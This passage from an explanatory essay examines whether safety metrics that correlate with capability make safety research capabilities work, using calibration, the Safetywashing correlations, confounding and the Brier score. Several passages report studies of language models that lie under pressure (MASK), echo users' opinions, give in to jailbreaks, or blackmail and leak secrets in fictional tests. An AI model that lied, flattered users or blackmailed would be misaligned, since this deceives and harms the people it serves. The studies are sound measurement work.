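# Does a Safety Metric That Rises with Scale Make Safety Research Capabilities Research?

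## Safety metrics, safety techniques and general capabilities

AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the aim as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The two are hard to separate because many of the scores that researchers use to track trustworthiness also rise when a developer simply builds a bigger model with more data and computing power. One might conclude that work on such a score is ordinary capabilities research.

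That conclusion treats two questions as one. The first is whether more capable existing models score higher on the metric, which researchers answer by comparing many different models. The second is whether a particular change to a model makes it more capable, which they answer by comparing the same model with and without the change. The answers can differ, as they do for calibration.

### An example from calibration

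A model has good calibration if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. This counts as a safety property because people use the confidence figure to decide when to overrule a model. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

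$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. A model that claims 95% on every answer and gets 75% of them right scores 0.20.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) gave eleven small language models grade-school science questions from the ARC-Challenge test and asked each model for an answer and a confidence out of 100. Five of the models are from the Qwen2.5 family and differ mainly in size, which the table gives in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

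| Qwen2.5 model | Correct answers | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.168 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.139 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.014 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 |

Apart from a small exception at 3B, the raw calibration error falls as the models get larger and more accurate. Shen found that median confidence hardly depended on model size, lying between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model. The error falls because accuracy rises towards that confidence level.

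The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, a technique that converts each confidence figure to log-odds, divides by a single number T, and converts back. With T = 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). Shen picked T for each model on 200 separate questions. No value of T can move a figure from above 50% to below it, which is why the smallest model, right only a third of the time, keeps a large error. On the 3B model, temperature scaling cut the error from 0.229 to 0.014 without changing any answers, so accuracy stayed at 75.0%.

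Temperature scaling never changes a classifier's top answer, because it divides the scores of all the possible answers by the same positive number. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear rescaling of those scores that always leaves the predictions unchanged.

So calibration improves with capability across these models, but a technique that improves calibration adds no capability. The trend across models also isn't stable. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), the paper that made temperature scaling a standard tool, found the opposite trend in the image classifiers of its day, where deeper and wider networks made fewer mistakes but had worse calibration. On one image test, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5%, against 4.9% for an old five-layer network. Temperature scaling reduced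 the large network's calibration error to 1.3%, again without changing its accuracy.

Some safety scores barely change with capability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in individual people's lives, reports a Capability score and a harm score on which higher is safer. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Capability but 0.09 lower on the harm score. GPT-6.1-sol leads all fifteen models on Capability by 0.54, yet its harm score is barely above that of Kimi K2.6, which scores 1.06 lower on Capability. A flat trend, like a rising one, doesn't show whether a technique that improves the safety score also improves capabilities. A technique that raised the harm score could still make the model better at everything else.

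### The terms

Much of the vocabulary here comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to judging how a piece of AI research affects existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use *general capabilities* to mean, roughly, the qualities that make a model good at a broad range of ordinary tasks, such as accuracy, reasoning and the ability to make decisions over many steps. They limit the term to typical tasks because the no free lunch theorem shows that no learning algorithm beats any other on average over every mathematically possible task. Researchers can't measure general capabilities directly, so they use proxies. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and reward in Atari games. For language models, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart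 and colleagues, 2024), a study of how safety scores correlate with capability, combines results from twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one number. The twelve include ARC-Challenge, the test in Shen's experiment.

The boundary between safety and general capabilities is less clear than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper ends with a questionnaire for researchers that lists "helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions" as general capabilities, along with reasoning and planning. Many people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their operators intend, would count those two as safety. Two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement of a technique and still disagree about whether it is capabilities work, because they use different lists of general capabilities.

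A *safety metric* is a score meant to measure a safety property, such as honesty, calibration or resistance to attack, but it may also measure general capabilities. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, where honesty means that a model outputs only what it holds to be true. Accuracy is a general capability, so a model that learns more facts can score higher on truthfulness without becoming more honest.

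A *technique* is a specific change to how developers train or run a model, made to improve a safety property. Write S(M) for a model's safety score and C(M) for its general capabilities. Adding technique t to model M then has two effects:

$$\text{safety effect} = S(M+t) - S(M), \qquad \text{capability effect} = C(M+t) - C(M)$$

For temperature scaling on the 3B model, the safety effect is a drop of 0.215 in calibration error and the capability effect is zero. A capability effect can also be negative. Adversarial training trains a network on inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it. This makes image classifiers harder to fool, but Hendrycks and Mazeika note that it lowers their accuracy on normal images and makes training considerably more expensive.

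A *capabilities externality* is any advance in general capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. The term comes from economics, where an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Similarly, the advance may spread beyond the model the researchers worked on. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a small example from their own project, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. They judged this contribution to general capabilities research minor because other tools already gave similar speedups.

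*Differential safety progress* is improvement in safety beyond what the accompanying gain in capabilities would have brought anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika take the word "differentially" from a 2002 paper on existential risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They offer a weaker and a stricter standard. Under the weaker one, a technique must improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, so it may raise capabilities somewhat as long as safety improves more than it would have by default. Under the stricter one, which they recommend to more cautious researchers, general capabilities must stay about the same. Temperature scaling meets both standards. A technique that made a model far more honest and slightly better at mathematics would meet only the weaker one.

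### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the idea with a diagram that plots a safety metric against general capabilities. Starting from model A, a researcher trying to raise the safety metric can arrive at model B, which scores higher on safety and is exactly as capable as A, or at model C, which scores higher on safety and is also more capable. B and C look equally successful to anyone who considers only the safety metric.

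Shen's numbers can stand in for all three. Let A be the 3B model as it comes, with 75.0% of answers right and a calibration error of 0.229. B is the same model after temperature scaling: still 75.0%, now with an error of 0.014. C is the 14B model, with 91.8% right and an error of 0.023. On calibration error alone B comes out slightly ahead of C, and nothing in the score reveals that one is the old model with its confidence figures corrected and the other is a model nearly five times the size. (The fit is loose in one place. Hendrycks and Mazeika have in mind a researcher who reaches C while working on safety, and nobody builds a 14B model to fix calibration.)

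Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's effect on overall safety mixed. Raising a safety metric makes a model safer if everything else stays equal, but C's general capabilities have also risen, and these can make a model safer or more dangerous. A more capable model avoids more failures and might help people make wiser decisions. It can also do more damage if someone malicious uses it or people lose control of it. The AI Safety Book's page *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of a language model whose better reasoning helps it avoid harmful or unhelpful answers but may also make it better at deceiving people. Intelligence does not guarantee good conduct. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, on which an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind.

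Unlike the total for B, the total for C therefore contains a term whose sign nobody knows. "Mixed" means only this, not that C is worse than A or B. Hendrycks and Mazeika explicitly say that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves.

In the calibration example, C is in one respect the safer model. Shen also tested which models could answer on their own, passing doubtful questions to a human, with a guarantee (at 95% confidence) that no more than 20% of the answers they kept would be wrong. The 14B model met that guarantee while keeping 99.8% of the science questions. The 3B model could not meet it at any confidence threshold, even after recalibration. A quarter of its answers were wrong, and its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. Rescaling could not fix this, because it moves all the scores up or down together. B's gain is therefore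 cleaner than C's, but it is a gain on one metric, and its value depends on how much of the safety problem that metric captures, which the diagram does not show.

### Why the distinction matters

Hendrycks and Mazeika worry that well-meant safety work can make the dangers of AI arrive sooner. What matters is whether safeguards arrive first. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which deals with AI systems that do AI research, raises the possibility that dangerous capabilities will arrive before the safeguards against them, and adds that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development goes twice as fast, people have half as long to use each generation of AI systems for safety research before the next one replaces it, so they will have done less safety research by the time any given level of capability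 arrives. If this is right, safety has to advance faster than capabilities, and a technique that advances both may improve safety less than its score suggests.

Safety and capabilities may also share bottlenecks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that alignment problems may hold capabilities back, since nobody can make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research. If so, solving those problems would speed up capabilities progress. The LessWrong post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises a similar worry about making AI systems better at alignment research, because the weaknesses that limit them there, such as poor reasoning on questions without a checkable answer, plausibly limit them in AI development too. One commenter replied that AI companies already push so hard on general skills that safety researchers could add little.

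Labeling research as safety work also affects where money and talent go. Ren and colleagues observe that widely used benchmarks influence funding and research effort, and that researchers have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work when they apply for grants. They call passing off capability gains as safety progress *safetywashing*. A funder misled by it pays for work that companies would have done anyway. But a funder who rejected calibration research because calibration scores rise with scale would have made the opposite mistake and turned down temperature scaling.

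## What a correlation across models measures

To find out how easily capability gains could be mistaken for safety progress, Ren and colleagues calculated the *capabilities correlation* of dozens of safety metrics. This is the rank correlation, across a set of models, between a safety metric and a score for general capabilities.

### The calculation

The raw material is a table B with one row for each of m models and one column for each of b capability benchmarks, where a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable as they stand, because models might range from 10% to 80% on a mathematics test but only from 70% to 85% on a common-sense test. Ren and colleagues therefore standardise each column, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

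$$\tilde{B}_{ij} = \frac{B_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

A value of +1 now means one standard deviation above the average model on that benchmark.

Next they reduce the b columns to one by principal component analysis. Picture each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's capabilities score is its position along that direction:

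$$\text{PC}_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \text{Var}(\tilde{B}w), \qquad \text{capabilities score}_i = (\tilde{B} \cdot \text{PC}_1)_i$$

This amounts to a weighted sum of the model's standardised results, with the most weight on benchmarks that rise and fall with the others. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the forum post that introduced the paper, asked why a plain average wouldn't be enough. Co-author adamk thought the weights were more principled but suspected that an average would give very similar results.

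The last step is Spearman's rank correlation. Ren and colleagues first turn every safety metric so that higher means safer (an attack's success rate becomes its failure rate, for example). They then rank the models by capabilities score and by safety metric and correlate the two rankings. If no models tie, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

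The Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The five Qwen2.5 models in Shen's calibration experiment rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from least to most accurate, and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 from worst to best raw calibration. Two models differ by one place each, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90% in the notation of Ren and colleagues.

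### The 2024 results

The main analysis covers 26 open-weight chat models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B. The twelve capability benchmarks include tests of medical knowledge, school mathematics, logic and common sense. The first principal component explains 70.8% of the variance in the models' scores. Even if the benchmarks were unrelated, it would explain roughly a fifth of the variance because of chance correlations among so few models.

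Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or hold a conversation. For these models, the first component captures 78.3% of the variance. The table shows some of the results.

| Safety metric | What a high score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% | 90.5% |
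| ETHICS | Agreement with common moral judgments | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that a judge model, standing in for people, rates highly | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions for different demographic groups | 33.2% | 14.1% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resisting text that a search algorithm has optimised | −28.4% | −61.5% |
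| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts collected from the internet | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| TAP jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that another model writes and refines | −42.8% | −78.7% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's own opinion | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −92.5% |

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce harmful content that its developer trained it to refuse. QuALITY is a reading test, included among safety metrics because researchers use it in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The WMDP figure follows almost directly from how the benchmark is scored, because a model gets a high safety score by answering questions about hazardous biology wrongly, and models that know more biology in general get more of them right.

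Tests of the same safety property can have very different correlations. Among tests of robustness to attack, the correlation is −28% to −43% for jailbreaks but 81.5% for ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool older models. The way researchers score a test can matter as much as its questions. When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation is 32.8% if answers are scored only for truthfulness, which allows "I have no comment", and 72.9% if they must also be informative. The correlation for calibration is also very high or fairly low depending on the formula used to measure it.

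Ren and colleagues found a rough pattern in the ethics metrics. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise what people consider wrong, rise with capability. More capable models score worse on the sycophancy test and on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games, both of which test how a model tends to behave. The correlation with capability is −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI's Utility score and −46.1% for its Power score. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction between what a model can recognise and what it tends to do without measuring the correlation.

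### How high is high?

Ren and colleagues compare safety metrics' correlations with capabilities to two other correlations. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average across the chat models. They argue that a safety metric whose correlation with general capabilities is in that region is not very distinct from them. They count anything below 40% as low, and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate highly with capabilities.

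The 67.5% figure is a lenient standard because it compares one benchmark with another, while a capabilities correlation compares one benchmark with a composite of twelve, which is less noisy. A closer comparison is how well each of the twelve capability benchmarks correlates with the composite. Among chat models the average is 83%, which is slightly generous because each benchmark is itself part of the composite. By that standard TruthfulQA and ETHICS look like ordinary capability benchmarks, and QuALITY matches the best of them. But the lowest of the twelve, a competition mathematics test called MATH, correlates at 61.5%. That is just below the 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, a ranking of models by users' votes that Ren and colleagues treat as a measure of alignment. MATH clearly measures a capability, so no cutoff on this scale cleanly separates capability tests from everything else.

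The sample is also small. Even if the 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0% to 70%. They aren't independent, since eight of them are Qwen1.5 models of different sizes. Noise could easily explain the difference between 33% and 45%, but not the much larger difference between QuALITY and the jailbreaks.

### Correlation and slope

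Rank correlation ignores how much a score changes. Suppose two safety metrics both rank models in exactly the order of their capabilities, but one rises from 60 to 62 between the weakest model and the strongest, while the other rises from 20 to 80. Both have a capabilities correlation of 100%, but only the second gives a developer a large improvement to advertise after training a bigger model.

The slope of a straight line through the points captures this difference. It is the number of points that the safety metric gains per unit of capabilities score:

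$$\text{slope} = r \cdot \frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_C}$$

Here r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of ranks, and the sigmas are the standard deviations of the safety metric and the capabilities score across models. Ren and colleagues mention slope in a diagram and a few remarks but never define it. In a comment on the forum post, nostalgebraist asked about this and pointed out that, once you know the correlation, the slope adds only information about how widely the scores vary. It would be clearer to report that variation directly, or to report only the slope, since a metric is useful for safetywashing exactly when it rises a lot as capabilities rise.

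In reply, adamk largely agreed. If weak and strong models score about the same on a metric, a technique aimed at that property will probably stand out, because capability gains change the score too little to hide the technique's effect. He thought this was usually true in practice but "definitely not always", and added that scores can bunch together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

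The paper has examples of each kind. TruthfulQA has a high correlation and a steep slope, which is steeper among chat models than among base models, so it is well suited to safetywashing. MACHIAVELLI has a moderate negative correlation of −49.9%, but its scores barely change from model to model, so the correlation describes the order of models that behave much alike. MoralChoice, a set of moral dilemmas, has a capabilities correlation of 46.7%, but most models score near 100%, which leaves almost no room for a bigger model or a better technique to show any improvement.

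### What the number forecasts

A capabilities correlation supports a forecast about scale. If developers keep the recipe behind these 26 models and make the models bigger, scores on QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA should rise without anyone working to improve them, and sycophancy should get worse. Capabilities can stand in for size here because, among the base models, the capabilities score has a rank correlation of 96.5% with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The safety metrics at the top of the table correlate with compute about as strongly as with capabilities (91.6% for QuALITY, 83.1% for TruthfulQA).

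The correlation depends on how the models were trained. For human-written jailbreaks, it is −79.2% across base models and −31.4% across chat models. This is probably because chat models have been trained to refuse harmful requests, while a more capable base model is just better at continuing whatever text it gets. For the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, the correlation is 30.8% across base models and −37.3% across chat models.

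In a comment on the forum post, shash42 argued that the method describes how AI progress has gone so far more than it describes the benchmarks. For instance, the WMDP correlation will turn positive if developers start removing hazardous knowledge from their best models. Anyone who wanted a lower correlation could also get one by picking models that had more safety work done on them. adamk accepted that the correlations depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks and don't show an intrinsic or causal link. He defended them as a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist with scale.

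TruthfulQA shows how such a forecast can fail. In early tests, larger models did worse because they had picked up more popular misconceptions from their training text. The trend reversed with still larger models, so a researcher who extrapolated from the early results would have wrongly predicted that scale makes models less truthful. adamk and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect the same reversal for sycophancy.

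### Newer models

Models have improved greatly since 2024, and three studies from 2026 show how well the findings have held up. In the broadest, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 after dropping those that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was designed to measure, rather than building a single capabilities score, and averaged the rank correlations within and between groups.

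Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with the other benchmarks in their own group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models looked less safe. The unsafe-behaviour group contains WMDP, a sycophancy test and questions about advanced AI risk, all of which also correlated negatively with capability in 2024. The findings held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it, so the unsafe-behaviour group as a whole has not shown the reversal that adamk and colleagues expected for sycophancy.

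Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This may be because the accuracy score averages two kinds of questions. In the 2024 figures, the ambiguous questions, where the right response is that the text doesn't give the answer, correlated at −37.3% with capabilities, while the questions with a definite answer in the text correlated at 76.8%.

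Some of the correlation between benchmarks also comes from their format. Two benchmarks that both use a language model as judge tend to rank models similarly, and sharing this format predicted similarity better than measuring the same concept did. A safety metric may therefore look independent of capabilities partly because it uses a judge model, while most capability tests count exact answers.

Safety scores also lack the common factor that makes a single capabilities score reasonable. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covers results from up to 192 models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models, on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted the data badly. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.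 Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the benchmarks that test these two behaviors had correlations between −67% and −77%. Making a model stricter can therefore raise its rank on one safety benchmark and lower it on another. One could still compute the correlation between an overall "safety score" and capabilities, but the result would depend mostly on which benchmarks went into the average.

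The choice of models can matter just as much. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models released in 2024 and 2025 and then enlarged the set. Their capabilities score combines MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The table shows how four correlations changed as they added models.

| Correlation between | Fewer models | More models |
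|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and not blackmailing or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios | −44% (21 models) | −16% (40 models) |
| Capabilities and resisting jailbreaks | 8% (21 models) | 34% (41 models) |
| MMLU and recognising harmless agent behaviour as harmless | 85% (9 models) | 16% (20 models) |
| Recognising harmless agent behaviour and not completing harmful tasks | −64% (7 models) | 2% (18 models) |

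Neither of the first two changes is large enough to rule out chance, as Wang and colleagues note. For the last row, they found that a quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 50% in either direction. They also found that models with similar capabilities scores but different developers differed in safety, which fits the idea that the training recipe matters a good deal. In a smaller result consistent with this, *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models turn to unsafe behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of about 10% between safety and a model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

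### Separating honesty from accuracy

If a safety metric tracks capabilities only because it mixes two properties, researchers can try to build one that separates them. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *Safetywashing*, does this for honesty, since TruthfulQA can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. MASK defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true.

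Their test has 1,500 examples, each built around a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a task, such as writing a press statement, in which a false statement would serve some goal. To establish what the model believes, the test separately asks it the same neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, adds two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. A judge model then extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. Honesty is the share of examples in which the model didn't lie, and accuracy is how often its belief matches the truth.

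Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty, so larger models tended to be more accurate but to lie more often under pressure. Among the leading models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

The measurement has weaknesses. The judge-based pipeline agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. The test doesn't count a lie when a model evades the question or gives inconsistent answers about a fact. Smaller models hold less consistent beliefs, so they get some credit for being confused, which may explain part of the negative correlation. Still, the contrast with accuracy is large, and both scores come from the same models and questions.

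Deliberate changes also raised honesty on MASK. Instructing Llama-2-7B to be honest and truthful raised its honesty score by 12.2 percentage points, and the 13B version gained 8.8. Training that pushes a model's internal activations towards those it has when told to be honest raised the smaller model's score by 6.6 points and the larger model's by 13.1.

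## Why the correlation does not show what a technique does

The MASK researchers compared Llama-2-7B with itself when they told it to be honest and measured the change. A capabilities correlation compares different models, which differ in much more than capability. Epidemiologists have long known that such differences can make a comparison misleading.

### Cause and association

*Causal Inference* (2024), a standard textbook, defines a causal effect as a difference between two outcomes for the same individual. One of its examples is Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. If he would have lived without the new heart, the transplant caused his death. Hera also receives a heart and lives, but she would have lived anyway, so the transplant had no effect on her survival. Write $Y^{a=1}$ for a person's outcome with the treatment and $Y^{a=0}$ for the same person's outcome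 without it. The treatment has an effect on that person if

$$Y^{a=1} \neq Y^{a=0}$$

A technique's capability effect, C(M+t) − C(M), has the same form. Nobody can observe both outcomes for Zeus, but AI researchers can copy a model and apply the technique to only one copy. If the technique is part of training from the start, they have to train the model twice, which costs more and adds some chance variation between the runs.

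An association, by contrast, compares different individuals. Of the 20 members of Zeus's extended family, 13 had a heart transplant. Seven of those 13 died (54%), as did three of the seven who had no transplant (43%). But the textbook also lists what would have happened to each person either way, which no real study could do. Ten of the 20 would have died if everyone had had a transplant, and ten would have died if nobody had, so the average effect is zero. The gap in death rates would be unsurprising if the people who got transplants were sicker to begin with. The textbook calls this discrepancy between association and causation *confounding*.

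Confounding can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose aspirin halves the risk of death, but doctors mostly prescribe it to people with a high risk of heart disease, so people on aspirin die 1.5 times as often as people who aren't. A doctor who looked only at the death rates of the two groups would wrongly conclude that aspirin is harmful and stop prescribing it.

### Six models

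AI developers don't apply safety techniques to models at random either. Suppose six models have capabilities from 1 to 6, and scale alone doesn't affect safety, so each would score 40 on some safety metric without any safety technique. The developer has a technique that adds 30 points to a model's score and doesn't change its capability, and uses it only on the three most capable models.

| Capabilities | Safety from scale alone | Technique used? | Measured safety |
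|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | No | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | No | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | Yes | 70 |
| 5 | 40 | Yes | 70 |
| 6 | 40 | Yes | 70 |

Models with equal scores share the average of their ranks, so the three lowest all get rank 2 and the three highest all get rank 5. Correlating these with the capability ranks gives

$$\rho = \frac{13.5}{\sqrt{17.5 \times 13.5}} \approx 0.88$$

That is about as high as the figure for QuALITY, the reading test at the top of the 2024 results. A seventh, more capable model trained without the technique would score 40. Someone who saw only the first and last columns might miss this and conclude that the metric is just a capability test and that scaling improves safety without further work.

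The table is just as misleading about the technique. Treated models have an average capability of 5 and untreated models an average of 2, so the technique seems to add three points of capability when it adds none. If the developer had used it on the three weakest models instead, it would seem to remove three points, and the correlation would be −0.88. The two cases differ only in which models the developer treated.

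A successful safety technique can also create a correlation without any confounding. Suppose the developer uses a different technique on all six models, and it works better on more capable ones, adding 5 points to the weakest, 10 to the next and so on up to 30. The correlation is 100%, and none of it would exist without the technique. adamk and colleagues hope for something like this. Their ideal is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capabilities, so that later models become safer as they become more capable.

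### The training recipe as a confounder

In the comments on their post, shash42 suggested that something like the six-model example may be happening in practice. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on, so extra safety work could explain why they score better. When adamk accepted in a reply that the correlations aren't causal, he added that the paper doesn't claim they will persist in models that incorporate new safety techniques.

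He also described the idea of a *model class*, which had been more prominent in an earlier draft. A model class is the mix of techniques used to make a model, such as adversarial training, unlearning (which tries to remove particular knowledge) or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. He thought the method made most sense when all the models came from one class, or even one family. The authors had expected RLHF to make truthfulness and low toxicity correlate with capabilities. They found different correlations for base and chat models on several tests of these properties, but the differences were smaller and less consistent than they had expected.

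Comparing only models with the same recipe solves the problem in the six-model example. Safety is 70 for all three treated models and 40 for all three untreated ones, so neither group has a trend. This makes the correlation a better guide to how a given recipe scales, but it still can't show what a technique does, because every model compared has had the same techniques.

Wang and colleagues have data that bear on this, with the developer as a proxy for the recipe. For each of the six developers with at least four models in the study's larger set, they calculated the correlation between capabilities and safety across that developer's models. Some correlations were positive and some negative, with an average of −14% for not blackmailing or leaking secrets and 26% for resisting jailbreaks. They then adjusted the safety rankings for capability and compared seven developers. The developer's effect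 size was 0.34 on the blackmail test and 0.57 on the jailbreak test, on a scale where 0 means the developer makes no difference and 1 means it accounts for all the remaining variation.

Models with similar scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, can have very different safety scores. Amazon's Nova Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large all get between 40% and 44% on GPQA. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an AI agent carries out, their safety scores are 0.76, 0.31 and 0.24 out of 1. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size and get 46.7% and 50.0% on GPQA, but their AgentHarm safety scores are 0.78 and 0.39.

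These comparisons don't isolate a technique either. Developers differ in data, training methods and much else, and Wang and colleagues say none of their developer results are causal. They had only a few models from each developer, and tests of knowledge may miss skills that matter for agents. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of the gap between the two Llama models could come from Llama 3.3 being better at finishing tasks. But if models with nearly equal capabilities can differ this much, a correlation across developers depends heavily on whose models are in the sample.

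### The Brier score

The correlation is not a reliable guide to techniques, because a technique can improve a metric that closely tracks capabilities without improving capabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is an example of such a metric. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

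Ren and colleagues flipped the score so that higher means better and correlated it with accuracy on the same questions. The correlation was 95.5% across chat models answering MMLU, the general knowledge test, and 98.5% across image classifiers. The correlations were 20.1% and 15.2% for root mean square calibration error, which, like expected calibration error, measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

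The reason is that the Brier score adds together two quantities. Let C be the model's stated confidence and p(C) the share of right answers among those it gives with that confidence. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(p(C) - C)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p(C)\,(1 - p(C))\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration error is zero if the model's confidence always matches its accuracy. The refinement term is zero if every group of answers with the same confidence is either entirely right or entirely wrong. If a model always gives the same confidence and is right more than half the time, its refinement term falls as its accuracy rises.

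If a model is right 70% of the time and its stated confidence is always 90%, its calibration error is (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04 and its refinement is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, for a total score of 0.25. Correcting its stated confidence to 70% removes the calibration error and improves the score to 0.21, even though its answers stay the same.

| Model | Right | Says | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
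|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 70% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Weaker model, corrected | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Stronger model | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The stronger model in the last row is overconfident, yet its score is less than half that of the perfectly calibrated weaker model. Across models with very different accuracies, refinement largely determines the ranking. When a researcher corrects the confidence of a single model, refinement stays the same and only calibration error changes. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on one model, but call it highly misleading for comparing models. When they tuned each chat model's temperature, which reduces miscalibration, the correlation between Brier score and accuracy on MMLU rose from 95.5% to 99.9%, which is consistent with refinement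 largely determining the ranking.

### Training for calibration

Correcting the confidence figures after the fact is a simple case, because it can't affect the answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a technique that could have affected them, because it changes how the model learns. Developers commonly train models to reason with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer. Their alternative, called RLCR, has the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward:

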